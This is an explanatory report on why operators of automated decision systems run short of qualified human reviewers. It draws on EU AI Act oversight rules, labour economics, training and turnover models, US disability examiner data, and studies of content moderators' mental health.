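# Shortages of qualified human reviewers and the removal of human checks

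## Who reviews automated decisions, and what counts as a shortage of them

Many firms and public agencies let software make or recommend decisions about individual people, such as whether a post stays online, whether an insurer pays for a scan, or whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit. Many of these processes include a human check, in which a person reviews some of the decisions before they take effect or after someone appeals. The operator, meaning the firm or agency that runs the process, usually chooses whether to have a human check and how many decisions it covers. People who can do the checking are sometimes hard to find, and some operators respond by checking less or not at all. It is often unclear whether these operators couldn't find reviewers or didn't want to pay for them.

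An insurer might receive a request for an MRI scan of a knee. Its software compares the diagnosis code and treatment history with the plan's rules, finds no record of the required six weeks of physiotherapy, and recommends refusal. The recommendation goes into a queue for a human reviewer, who reads a scanned letter in the file, sees that the patient had the physiotherapy with a different provider, and approves the scan. Without the reviewer, the insurer would have refused the scan because its software had applied the rules correctly to an incomplete record.

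The check is there mainly to catch errors of this kind, which the software cannot detect. It also gives the patient someone who can answer for the decision. Both purposes depend on the reviewer actually examining the case. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that rules on human oversight assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, whatever the volume. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece with no new data, similarly argue that review can be nominal if the reviewer lacks time, evidence or authority. For example, a reviewer with forty seconds for the knee file would probably have agreed with the software.

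### Three grades of reviewer

Reviewers differ in what they must know and, above all, in how long it takes to learn. A content moderator at a social media company works from written rules that take weeks to learn. The job requires judgement and often a particular language, but not a diploma, and the company can create its own training.

A claims examiner, who decides whether an insurer or benefits agency should pay, has more to learn, including regulations, medical vocabulary, and the ways files go wrong. Examiners learn much of this only by working through real files with someone experienced, which takes a year or more.

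Physicians and lawyers are licensed specialists. They may review automated decisions only after a public authority or professional body has admitted them to the profession, which requires years of study that an operator cannot shorten.

Training times vary similarly in other occupations. According to *Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013), a book of case studies from American health care and teaching, formal training takes as little as one week for some home care workers, two years or more for many technicians and skilled tradespeople, four years of college for engineers, and even longer in medicine.

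Examiners differ from specialists such as physicians in length of training and also in being able to qualify by working their way up. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *A General View of the Technological Professions*, found the same contrast between engineering and medicine. The number of American engineers grew by about 333,000 between 1940 and 1950, before accounting for deaths and retirements, while engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates. They inferred that most of the new engineers who were already over 25 in 1940 had learned on the job. Medicine had no comparable route. An operator that suddenly needs examiners can therefore look for partly trained people among its clerks and junior staff, but it has to find physicians who are already qualified.

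### Where the demand for qualification comes from

A qualified reviewer has the training, experience or licence that the check requires. Operators have reason to want one because untrained reviewers miss errors and provoke appeals. In other cases the law requires one, as in the American states where a physician must review certain refusals of treatment.

The European Union's AI Act has a more general rule for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance. Content moderation is not on that list, so what a moderator must know depends on other laws or the operator's own standards. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires "deployers", roughly the operators discussed here, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary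 support". Under Article 14, as Naito summarises it, the overseers must be able to monitor the system and to detect and address anomalies. For some biometric identifications, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Reviewers need authority as well as competence, which narrows the pool. A clerk who knows the rules perfectly may still not qualify if overruling the software takes a manager's signature. *EU AI Act Article 14 Human Oversight Deployer Requirements*, an unofficial commentary from Agent Liability EU, gives a halt procedure that has to pass through three levels of management as an example of ineffective oversight.

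Article 26(2) gives no number of reviewers, no minimum training and no minimum time per decision. The operator first decides what is "necessary" on each of these points, and regulators and courts decide later. So an operator short of reviewers has some room to decide that it needs fewer of them, or less qualified ones.

The requirement is also not yet in force for high-risk systems. It was to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that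 the wording on competence is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July. In the meantime, a weaker duty concerns staff knowledge of AI in general. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), operators must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, while Cooley describes a shift of emphasis towards help from the Commission and the member states.

As of December 2026, European operators of stand-alone systems have about a year to prepare. That is roughly long enough to train a claims examiner, but training a doctor takes far longer.

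### How supply responds to pay

Higher pay attracts people to a job, but how many, and how soon, varies enormously. Economists express the response as the elasticity of labour supply:

elasticity = percentage rise in the number of people willing to do the job ÷ percentage rise in pay

If a 10% rise in pay increases the number of willing workers by 20%, the elasticity of supply is 2, and economists call the supply elastic. If the same rise brings in only 1% more workers, the elasticity is 0.1 and the supply is inelastic. Elasticity also depends on how much time passes after the raise. Doubling radiologists' pay will not produce more radiologists within a week, though some may agree to work longer hours. After fifteen years there may be many more. Barnow and colleagues write that, in the extreme case, supply is fixed in the short run and higher wages produce no additional qualified workers,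 which they say is often so for highly skilled work.

They define an occupation as short of workers when, over a sustained period, employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at a particular wage, under particular conditions, in a particular place. The period must be sustained because some jobs are always empty while employers look for someone. They also warn that an occupation can look well supplied and still contain a shortage. Their example is programmers, whom official statistics count as one group although an employer may need someone who knows a particular language. Similarly, a platform can have more English-speaking moderators than it needs and still lack people to review posts in Burmese.

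### Shortages that last while pay is rising

Older definitions differ mainly in what they treat as the sign of a shortage. Blank and Stigler, as quoted by Barnow and colleagues, say a shortage exists when the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number demanded at the salaries paid in the recent past. Pay then rises, and some of the work passes to lower-paid people with less training. When that work is a human check, passing it on is a form of dilution, in which the check stays but less qualified people do it, or do it in less time.

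On this definition, the sign of a shortage is rising relative pay, which means pay data can contradict claims of a shortage. In the 1950s there was much alarm in the United States about a lack of engineers. The free-market Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* reports that Blank and Stigler found engineers' pay had fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, dentists, lawyers and factory workers.

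Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, studied the same market and thought that a shortage could persist even while pay adjusted. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, sets out their reasoning. An employer needs time to notice that its offers no longer attract anyone and to decide on a higher salary, and workers need time to hear of it and move. If demand keeps growing meanwhile, pay rises but stays below the level that would end the shortage. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage, and its sign is posts that stay vacant.

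Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets at once. For a single market it comes down to a few lines. Let X be the number of vacant posts. Demand grows by e posts a year. Employers raise pay by k dollars a year for each vacancy, and each extra dollar removes m vacancies, because more people apply and because employers make do with fewer. Then

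change in X per year = e − k·m·X

and X climbs from zero towards e/(k·m), where it stays. With made-up numbers: the need for reviewers grows by 10 a year, each extra dollar of hourly pay removes 5 vacancies, and operators raise hourly pay by 10 cents a year for every post they cannot fill. Vacancies build up to 20. At that point pay is rising by $2 a year, which removes 10 vacancies annually, exactly as many as growth adds. Pay goes on rising and 20 posts remain empty. If operators reacted twice as fast there would be 10 empty posts, but pay would still end up rising by $2 a year.

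This model has no training delay. Workers respond immediately to the pay offered, so the shortage comes only from employers' slowness and continued growth. If the model included a year of training, vacancies would take longer to close.

The Cato Institute's *There Is No Labor Shortage* argues that a vacancy at the going wage is not a shortage. Its example is car dealers who complain that they cannot find mechanics. On this view, the dealers do not offer more because customers would not pay the higher repair bills, which means customers do not want the work at a price that covers its cost. An operator that could fill its moderator posts by next month with a better offer does have a budget problem rather than a shortage. The argument is much weaker where no offer would produce a trained person in time. It also assumes that whoever pays for the work benefits from it. In the knee case, the insurer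 pays for the reviewer and the patient gets the scan, so the amount the insurer will spend on review is a poor measure of what the review is worth.

Veneri quotes another definition, from Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel's 1960s study of skilled occupations in Chicago and St. Louis, which counted only positions "for which there were budgeted funds". An agency under a hiring freeze has no budgeted vacancies, so by this definition it has no shortage, however large its backlog. It may still have what economists call a social demand shortage, meaning fewer workers than some goal or norm calls for. Economists use the term cautiously because it depends on who sets the norm. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) gives a practical reason to distinguish this from a shortage in which employers compete for workers. That competition raises pay, which tends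 to correct the shortage, but when a nation needs more workers than employers are offering to hire, no such pressure attracts them.

The standard for human checks is usually fairly definite, because the operator or the law has said which decisions a person should review. An operator is therefore short of reviewers when it needs more qualified reviewers than it has to carry out its checks to the stated standard, and the gap lasts longer than it normally takes to fill a post. This definition is broader than that of Barnow and colleagues because it includes unfunded posts, and it applies whatever the cause of the shortage.

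### One gap with four possible causes

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a day and the operator's policy is to have a person review 20% of them, or 2,000. Each review takes 6 minutes, so the day's reviews take 200 hours. Each reviewer spends 6 hours of a shift reviewing, so the operator needs 200 ÷ 6 = 33.3 reviewers, which rounds up to 34. It has 20, so it is short by 14.

The 20 reviewers have 120 hours, enough to review 1,200 decisions. The other 800 join a backlog or take effect unreviewed, unless the operator spreads the same hours over all 2,000 and gives each one 3.6 minutes instead of 6. Naito writes the general constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of items, L is the time each needs, and C is the time reviewers have. Naito also cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of shorter reviews. When examiners received promotions that cut the hours allotted to each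 application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Nothing in the arithmetic tells us why 14 people are missing. There are four possibilities, each with its own remedy.

The operator may be **pay-limited**, meaning that people who could do the job exist and would take it for more money. Suppose it employs 20 moderators at $20 an hour, while a nearby warehouse pays $23 for less stressful work. The operator may hesitate to raise its offer because it can hardly pay newcomers more than existing staff. If it takes $27 an hour to attract 14 more moderators, the hourly wage bill goes from 20 × $20 = $400 to 34 × $27 = $918, so each additional moderator costs $37 an hour. Sometimes the operator cannot set pay. Barnow and colleagues mention US agencies that recruited young economists at a fixed grade and ran short whenever the market paid more.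 Those agencies were also pay-limited, since more money would have filled the posts, although their managers had no power to offer it.

An operator is **time-limited** if the reviewers it needs have not been trained yet. For example, suppose 20 claims examiners were exactly enough to review the 6,000 decisions a day that software made until last month, when a new contract raised the total to 10,000. Plenty of applicants would accept the current salary, but none would be ready to review for a year. Hiring before the contract began would have prevented the shortage. Now the operator can start training new examiners and, until they are ready, borrow examiners from elsewhere, pay for overtime or let the backlog grow. Overtime alone would not be enough, because each of the 20 examiners would need to review for 10 hours a day.

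A **licence-limited** operator needs members of a profession that is too small to meet the total demand for it. Suppose the 2,000 decisions need a specialist physician, and hospitals cannot find enough of these physicians either. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) observe in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* that an employer cannot lower the minimum qualifications for a licensed occupation, which is the usual remedy for a shortage. The operator also does not control how many students medical schools admit. Closing the gap permanently requires more training places, easier recognition of foreign licences, or a change in the rule that reserves the review for this profession. Some professions have instead been raising their entry requirements. Barnow and colleagues note that pharmacists had recently made a doctorate a condition of entry and that physical therapists were aiming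 to do the same.

Finally, the operator may be **permission-limited**, meaning that qualified reviewers are available but it is not allowed to hire them. For example, a public agency with 20 funded posts and a hiring freeze cannot rehire former examiners, even if they live nearby, need no training and would return at their old salary. Only a legislature or a budget office can end this kind of shortage, and either could do so with one decision.

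### What would happen if pay doubled

A single question separates the four cases reasonably well. If pay doubled tomorrow, how many more qualified reviewers would be at work in three months, in two years and in ten? It amounts to reading the elasticity of supply at three dates. Going from 20 reviewers to 34 is a rise of 70%, so a doubling of pay closes the gap by a given date if the elasticity over that period is at least 0.7. For the invented operator the answers would look roughly like this:

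| Limit | After three months | After two years | After ten years | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 14 more | 14 more | 14 more | A better offer |
| Time | Almost none | 14 more | 14 more | Training, begun early enough |
| Licence | A few, taken from other work | A few, taken from other work | 14 more if the profession has grown | More training places, or a different rule on who may review |
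| Permission | None | None while the freeze lasts | None while the freeze lasts | A new budget or an end to the freeze |

The question is how the supply of reviewers would respond if pay doubled. Whether operators could afford the increase is a separate matter, and most could not or would not pay it. An agency with a fixed salary budget that employs 20 reviewers could employ only 10 at double the pay.

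The result also depends on whether one employer doubles its pay or all of them do. A single insurer that doubled its fees for physician reviewers could probably fill all 14 posts within weeks by taking physicians from other insurers and from hospitals, so its shortage would look pay-limited. If every insurer did the same, they would mostly be hiring the same physicians from one another, and the additional hours of review would reduce the time physicians spend with patients. For licensed specialists, the test therefore has to consider all employers of the profession together. The same caution applies, less strongly, to experienced examiners in a town with several insurers.

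The two-year answer changes if the number of decisions grows. If volume rises by 30% a year, the operator that needs 34 reviewers today will need 57 in two years. A class of 14 trainees that starts now will cover today's gap but leave the operator 23 reviewers short in two years. Naito shows that at this growth rate, doubling review capacity and then holding it constant delays the point at which work exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years. The result depends on volume continuing to compound, which Naito thinks is plausible where anyone may submit material, as in patent offices and courts, and less plausible where an institution controls its own caseload.

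Evidence on whether an operator faces a shortage is often thin. Veneri looked for American occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment and pay both grew much faster than average while unemployment stayed well below average. Only 7 of 68 met these criteria, and for 6 of those 7 she found little or no other sign of a tight labor market. Employers' own accounts also need care because, as Barnow and colleagues note, firms and trade associations sometimes gain by claiming a shortage, for instance when they want more visas for foreign workers. An operator that wants to stop paying for a human check has a similar reason to report that it cannot find the staff.

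The cause of a shortage can also change while its size stays the same. Suppose an unexpected jump in claims in January leaves an insurer 14 examiners short. The shortage is time-limited at first, because no salary could fill the gap before new examiners are trained. If the insurer is still 14 examiners short two years later and has not trained anyone, training time no longer explains the gap.

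## Training time and turnover: why headcount overstates review capacity

When an insurer that is 14 examiners short hires 14 people, it remains short of review capacity for months. During that time the new examiners decide few cases or none, and the experienced examiners who train them decide fewer than before. Examiners also leave every year and their replacements need training, so even a fully staffed team usually includes some trainees. Its headcount therefore overstates how much it can review.

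### A simple model of a review team

Suppose a team has N people and a fraction a of them (the attrition rate) leaves each year for any reason. If the operator replaces each leaver immediately, it hires aN people a year. If each new hire takes T years to reach full speed and quality (the time to proficiency), about aNT members of the team are still learning at any moment. A team of 100 with 19% annual attrition and a one-year time to proficiency therefore has about 19 trainees.

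The other N − aNT people are experienced, but each trainee takes up a share m of one experienced reviewer's time. Subtracting the trainees and the teaching time gives the team's effective capacity, measured in fully productive reviewers:

effective capacity = N − aNT − m·aNT = N[1 − aT(1 + m)]

If each trainee takes half of an experienced reviewer's time (m = 0.5), the 19 trainees take up the time of 9.5 experienced reviewers, and the team of 100 does the work of 71.5. The operator in the earlier example, which needed 34 reviewers working at full speed, would have to employ 48.

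The table gives the effective capacity of 100 people, still with m = 0.5, for other values.

| Attrition rate | Five weeks' training | One year | Eighteen months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 92.5 | 89 |
| 19% | 97 | 71.5 | 57 |
| 25% | 96 | 62.5 | 44 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 25 | Unworkable |

In the unworkable case 75 of the 100 people would be trainees, and teaching them would take more time than the other 25 have.

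The share of review capacity lost to turnover depends only on the attrition rate multiplied by the training time. A content moderation company that loses half its staff every year but trains replacements in five weeks keeps the same share of its capacity as an examiners' office that loses 5% a year and trains replacements for a year. With 50% turnover, the examiners' office would have a quarter of its nominal capacity.

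The model leaves out the easy cases that trainees handle before they are proficient, so actual capacity is somewhat higher. It also assumes that nobody leaves during training and that attrition stays constant however overworked the team becomes.

### Hiring surges and hiring freezes

The formula describes a team that replaces its leavers steadily. When hiring comes in bursts, capacity can move in the opposite direction to headcount.

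Suppose 20 trainees join 100 experienced reviewers, and each trainee takes up half of a reviewer's time (m = 0.5) during a year of training (T = 1). Teaching then uses the time of 10 reviewers, so 120 people do the work of 90 that year. After that they do the work of 120, if nobody has left. The team loses 10 reviewer-years of work in the first year and gains 20 in each later year, so it breaks even 18 months after the hiring, or T(1 + m) years in general. An operator that expects a rise in claims to last only one year would complete more reviews by not hiring.

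A hiring freeze raises review capacity at first, then lowers it. The steady team of 81 experienced reviewers and 19 trainees does the work of 71.5 experienced reviewers. Suppose the operator stops hiring for two years while 19% of the staff still leave at the end of each year. In the first year of the freeze, the trainees have qualified and nobody needs teaching, so the remaining 81 people do the work of 81. A manager who looked only at that year would think the freeze had made the office more efficient. In the second year there are 66 people, and by the time hiring resumes there are 53. The operator then takes on 47 trainees to get back to 100 people, and for the next year they do the work of 30.

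### Disability examiners in the United States

There are unusually detailed records on the examiners who decide whether Americans are medically eligible for federal disability benefits. These examiners work for state agencies that the federal Social Security Administration (SSA) fully funds. They collect each applicant's medical and employment records, sometimes thousands of pages, and judge how much the person can still work. Examiners make these decisions themselves rather than checking a program's, but checking automated benefit decisions would require much the same skills.

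According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025), an audit of fiscal years 2019 to 2023, between 13% and 25% of full-time examiners left each year, 19% on average. Over the same period, the average wait for a decision on a first application rose from 121 to 219 days. Pending applications nearly doubled, to 1.12 million, even though people filed 5% fewer in 2023 than in 2019.

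Total staffing at the state agencies hardly changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026) reports the equivalent of 13,149 full-time employees in 2019 and 13,166 in 2023. But the number of experienced examiners fell by 11%, according to the inspector general.

New examiners typically train for a year, during which experienced colleagues often have to reduce or stop their own casework. The auditors write that new hires generally take about two years to increase the number of cases an office clears. That is a little longer than the 18 months in the surge example, as one would expect if examiners are still fairly slow in their second year.

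In *Social Security Disability Claims Pending Determination*, SSA actuaries Goss and Stephens (2024) calculated how many examiners were free to decide cases. They counted anyone with less than a year's service as a trainee and assumed that one experienced examiner was teaching for every three trainees, which makes m one third.

| Fiscal year | All examiners | Trainees | Trained and not teaching | Decisions (millions) | Decisions per trained examiner not teaching |
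|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,021 | 296 | 6,627 | 3.79 | 572 |
| 2019 | 6,842 | 515 | 6,155 | 3.61 | 586 |
| 2020 | 6,979 | 755 | 5,973 | 3.07 | 514 |
| 2021 | 7,218 | 1,136 | 5,704 | 3.06 | 536 |
| 2022 | 7,088 | 1,195 | 5,494 | 2.99 | 545 |
| 2023 | 7,039 | 1,340 | 5,252 | 3.04 | 579 |

Between 2018 and 2023, the number of examiners stayed the same, but the number of decisions, including first-level appeals and reviews of people already receiving benefits, fell by 20%. The number of trained examiners who were not teaching fell by 21%, and Goss and Stephens conclude that this caused the fall in decisions.

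Nobody measured the teaching load, so the close match between 20% and 21% depends partly on the assumption that each trainee takes up one third of an experienced examiner's time. The supply of trained examiners would have fallen by 15% if teaching took no time, and by 24% if each trainee took up half of an experienced examiner's time.

With 19% attrition and a year of training, the simple model predicts that 19% of examiners will be trainees, which matches the actual share in 2023. Its prediction is too high for 2018, when only 4% were trainees. Attrition was 15% in 2019, the first year the auditors covered. If it was similar in 2018, an office that promptly replaced the examiners who left would have had several times as many trainees.

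The likely reason is that SSA had allowed the states very little hiring. Russell (2023), the head of North Carolina's disability office and president of the state directors' association, told Congress in *Written Testimony for October 26, 2023 Hearing* that the office lost 98 people in fiscal 2017 and hired none, then lost 53 in 2018 and hired 18. If other states were in a similar position, 2018 was like the first year of the freeze in the example, with few trainees and temporarily high output per employee. Some of the fall by 2023 would then have come from hiring again, and would have happened even if attrition had not risen.

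### How much the pandemic explains

The SSA Office of the Inspector General writes only that staff losses "coincided" with fewer decisions and longer waits. The pandemic, which came in the middle of the period, is an obvious alternative explanation. The Social Security Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the government on the programme, notes in a September 2025 brief that people had less access to medical care, and so to medical records, and that SSA changed some of its policies.

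The actuaries' yearly figures help separate the effects of the pandemic from those of losing experienced staff. In fiscal 2020, decisions fell by 15% while the number of available examiners, meaning trained examiners who were not teaching, fell by only 3%, so a lack of trained people explains little of that year's drop. By 2023 each available examiner was deciding slightly more cases than in 2018, but total decisions had still not recovered, because far fewer examiners were available. The pandemic seems to account for most of the initial fall, and the loss of experienced staff for most of what remained three years later. The two causes overlap somewhat, since Russell also blames the pandemic for some of the departures.

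Waiting times are a weaker guide to staffing than the number of decisions, because some delays do not involve the examiner. *How to improve the Social Security Administration's efficiency* (Raderman and Mansell, 2025) reports that nearly half of medical records reach the state agencies by post or fax, and that records sent through modern health software arrive almost three weeks sooner. An application can sit for weeks because a doctor's office has not answered a letter, and hiring more examiners would not shorten that delay.

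Waits can also keep growing after capacity starts to recover. In fiscal 2024, the number of experienced examiners rose from 5,594 to 6,072, and decisions on first applications rose by 15%. New applications still outnumbered decisions, and the average wait reached 238 days.

Later events also resemble the freeze example. SSA stopped the states from hiring again. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Needs to Address the Trump Administration Turmoil* (2025), from a think tank critical of the administration's staff cuts, reported that the state agencies were still under the freeze and expected to lose 5% of their staff. Output per employee was 246 cases per year of full-time work in 2024. SSA's *FY27 President's Budget Overview* (April 2026) reports a rise to 276 in 2025 and estimates 312 for 2026. The backlog shrank to 862,000 by May 2026, according to SSA's *SSA Testimony FY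 2027 Budget* (2026).

This is what one would expect when large classes of trainees qualify and no new trainees replace them, but there are other explanations. From June 2024, examiners had to look at only the last 5 years of an applicant's work instead of the last 15, which saves time on many files. The recent figures also include cases that federal staff helped to complete. The think tank attributes much of the drop in the backlog to a long decline in applications.

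Output per employee should fall when the states start hiring large numbers of people again if much of the improvement came from having few trainees, but the gain should last if it came from the simpler rules. In 2024 Goss and Stephens projected that, with staffing held at its 2023 level, pending first applications would more than triple by 2033. So far the backlog has fallen with fewer staff, which suggests that forecasts should not rely on headcount and training time alone.

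### Pay in Vermont and Montana

Examiner attrition varies greatly between states. In the inspector general's audit, Vermont and Rhode Island had the lowest rate, at 4.6% a year. Montana had the highest, although the audit gives it as 44.8% in the text and 62.8% in a table. On average, 54% of Montana's examiners were trainees, compared with 2% in Vermont. Montana's managers said the office lost more than 100 years of combined experience in 2022 and 2023.

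Vermont's managers credit their lower attrition to a change in the examiner's job grade. State personnel departments set pay by job class, and many still group examiners with jobs that were once comparable but need less technical knowledge. When Vermont reviewed the examiner's grade for the first time in 15 years, it created a career ladder with higher pay. The auditors report that other offices that had regraded the job also had lower attrition.

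This suggests that low pay caused part of the shortage, but the evidence is not strong. The audit gives no figure for Vermont's attrition before the change, so it can't show how far attrition fell. Even at the new grade, some examiners left because they found the work too intense.

GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, compared state disability examiners with the federal employees who decide veterans' disability claims. The veterans' examiners earned $49,684 on average in 2002, while the state examiners earned $40,464. About 6% of the veterans' examiners left each year, compared with 13% of the state examiners. The jobs were similar, but GAO could not tell whether the veterans' examiners were also more experienced, which would explain some of the pay difference.

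GAO's survey of 52 state directors also shows why the model's constant attrition rate is optimistic. Nearly two-thirds said departures had increased the caseloads of those who stayed, and more than two-thirds said large caseloads were among the reasons people left. New hires were especially likely to leave, and 25% of the examiners hired in fiscal 2001 did so in the following year. If a quarter of the 20 trainees in the surge example left as soon as they qualified, the team would end up with the capacity of 115 reviewers instead of 120.

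The model poorly predicts the difference in output between Vermont and Montana. With a year's training and m = 0.5, it predicts that capacity will be 93% of headcount in Vermont and 33% in Montana, where attrition was 44.8%. Each Vermont employee should therefore have decided nearly three times as many cases as each Montana employee, but Vermont averaged 177 cases per year of full-time work and Montana averaged 243. Kansas lost almost half its examiners annually but had the third-highest output in the country.

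The auditors do not explain this. Offices may differ in how difficult their cases are and how soon they give trainees real work. High output may also cause turnover, since an office that demands more decisions from each examiner will probably lose more examiners, and GAO's directors named high production targets as a reason for leaving. The model is more useful for tracking one workforce over time than for ranking offices. Applicants waited an average of 125 days in Vermont and 189 in Montana.

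### Permission to hire

Higher pay could not have filled a post without SSA's permission to hire. States set examiners' salaries, but SSA decides each year how many examiners they may hire, and it often decides late because Congress has not passed a budget. The state must then complete its own hiring procedures, which typically take nine months in New Jersey. Several offices told the SSA Office of the Inspector General that SSA's permission had expired before they could finish hiring. Russell reported that North Carolina hired 200 people and lost 333 over fiscal years 2015 to 2018.

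A shortage of federal money only partly explains the hiring freezes. SSA officials told the auditors, reasonably, that if they let the states hire all year round, the next year's budget might not cover the new salaries. GAO reported that SSA froze hiring in 2003 partly to avoid having to lay off state examiners later. But the Social Security Advisory Board found that the freezes apply even when a state agency still has federal money in its budget for the vacant posts, so in those cases the freeze alone prevents the hiring.

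North Carolina's figures suggest that applicants were available there too. The office hired 131 people in fiscal 2016, when SSA allowed it, and none the next year. Suitable applicants are unlikely to have disappeared in the meantime, so the limit was SSA's permission. Montana was evidently able to hire, since more than half its examiners were trainees, but it could not keep people. Better pay might have helped, as it seems to have done in Vermont, although Montana's managers also had to deal with the difficulty of the work.

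Training time then prolongs a shortage that began for another reason. After SSA lifts a hiring freeze, training time limits a state's capacity for one or two years, and for longer if a depleted staff has to train a large class. The Board cites a 2022 survey of state directors in which 30.5% of examiners in the median office were in their first two years, as were 82% in one office. Licensing does not limit the supply of examiners, though the offices were also short of the medical consultants who work with them.

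Despite these problems, SSA continued to have examiners review claims. Applicants waited longer, and SSA shortened the work history that examiners must check, which made each case somewhat quicker to decide. The auditors also recommended considering artificial intelligence for an especially laborious step, assessing whether an applicant's skills would transfer to another job.

### Insurance adjusters

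The nearest private counterpart to a disability examiner is an insurance adjuster, who investigates claims and works out what the insurer owes. Comparable evidence on adjusters is harder to find. GAO looked for turnover data on private-sector employees doing work similar to that of disability examiners and found none complete enough for a valid comparison.

If adjusters also need a year to learn the job, an insurer that loses 19% of them annually has the same 71.5% of its nominal capacity as a state office. But the insurer has more freedom to respond. It sets its own salaries, can advertise a post on the day someone resigns, and can reverse a hiring freeze because it made that decision itself. A persistent shortage of adjusters at a single insurer is therefore more likely to be pay-limited than a shortage of state examiners.

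Retirements are the easiest losses to prepare for, because an employer knows its employees' ages. Suppose 10 of an insurer's 100 adjusters will retire next year. If it hires 10 successors now, it pays 10 extra salaries for a year and does the work of 95 adjusters while the newcomers learn, then returns to the work of 100. If it waits until the 10 have gone, it saves those salaries but does the work of 85 for a year. The insurer is time-limited that year only because it hired late.

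## Psychological harm as a cause of turnover among content moderators

Departures caused by psychological harm can be harder to predict than retirements, because an employer may not learn that the work has made someone ill until that person stops turning up. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) reports that platforms and AI companies rely on hundreds of thousands of people to review harmful posts. Some of these moderators spend hours a day looking at killings, child abuse and suicides. Psychologists have reasonable evidence that moderators suffer, but hardly any that psychological symptoms are the main reason they leave, although symptoms caused by the material are commonly blamed for turnover and the resulting shortage of reviewers. Whether departures cause a shortage also depends on who else could do the job.

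### Disturbing material and symptoms

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 49% scored high enough for probable depression and 26% for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which involves intrusive memories and avoidance of reminders of the trauma. Among 19 moderators in the Seattle area, the figures were 42% and 26%.

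The Seattle study also included a comparison group and diagnostic interviews, and both make the questionnaire figures look less alarming. The comparison group was 26 data labellers and technical support workers with similar pay and education. On the questionnaires, 15% of them had probable PTSD and 31% had probable depression, and the differences from the moderators' rates were not statistically significant. When trained interviewers assessed everyone, only 1 of the 19 moderators met the criteria for current PTSD, although 5 (26%) had passed the questionnaire's threshold. Three moderators had a current mood disorder. Nobody in the comparison group had either condition. The moderators' PTSD symptoms were clearly more severe on average than the comparison group's, though mostly too mild for a diagnosis. The 26% is therefore a better estimate of how many moderators report serious symptoms than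 of how many have PTSD.

The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material did not predict how severe their symptoms were. This does not show that exposure is harmless, and Gauthier and colleagues suspect that employers' limits kept the range of hours too narrow to reveal an effect. The international moderators averaged 3.0 hours a day and the Americans 4.7, and few did much more than four. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed but did not have more PTSD symptoms. Negative thoughts, general stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking to forget a problem, were stronger predictors. However, the questionnaire on negative thoughts covers how often people think of themselves as failures, which is partly a measure of depression itself, so it is bound to predict depression well.

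In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) found a link between moderators' psychological distress and how often they saw distressing material. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a company that serves the entertainment industry, and 24.4% had moderate to severe distress. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly, a large gap given the average score of 10.7. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it less than monthly.

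Neither study measured moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been unwell. Spence and DeMarco also asked how often people saw material they found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more posts distressing and so report more exposure, which would explain part of the relationship.

Clinical histories are better evidence of whether the job or the illness came first. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric record who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had daily panic attacks, avoided her own son, and had difficulty working. Therapy and medication helped only partly. Moderation can probably cause PTSD in a healthy person, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

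### Who is missing from the surveys

People who feel harmed by their work may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would exaggerate the problem. Spence and DeMarco largely avoided this self-selection because 80% of the company's moderators responded. But even a perfect response rate would leave out former staff, and this survivor bias makes the work look safer than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 moderators develop severe symptoms from the job, 20 of those 30 quit, and healthy newcomers replace them. A survey of the current team would then show severe symptoms in 10%, although the job has harmed 30 people.

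One way to look for survivor bias is to survey people who have left. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 moderators in Africa, 83 of them former moderators. Among those who had worked on TikTok, the 34 former moderators averaged 21.1 on the same distress scale, and the 44 current ones averaged 17.2. Survivor bias would produce this difference, but unemployment may also contribute, since former moderators who had found other work were considerably less distressed than those who had not. The survey also recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be overrepresented. That may be one reason its overall average was twice the one Spence and DeMarco found.

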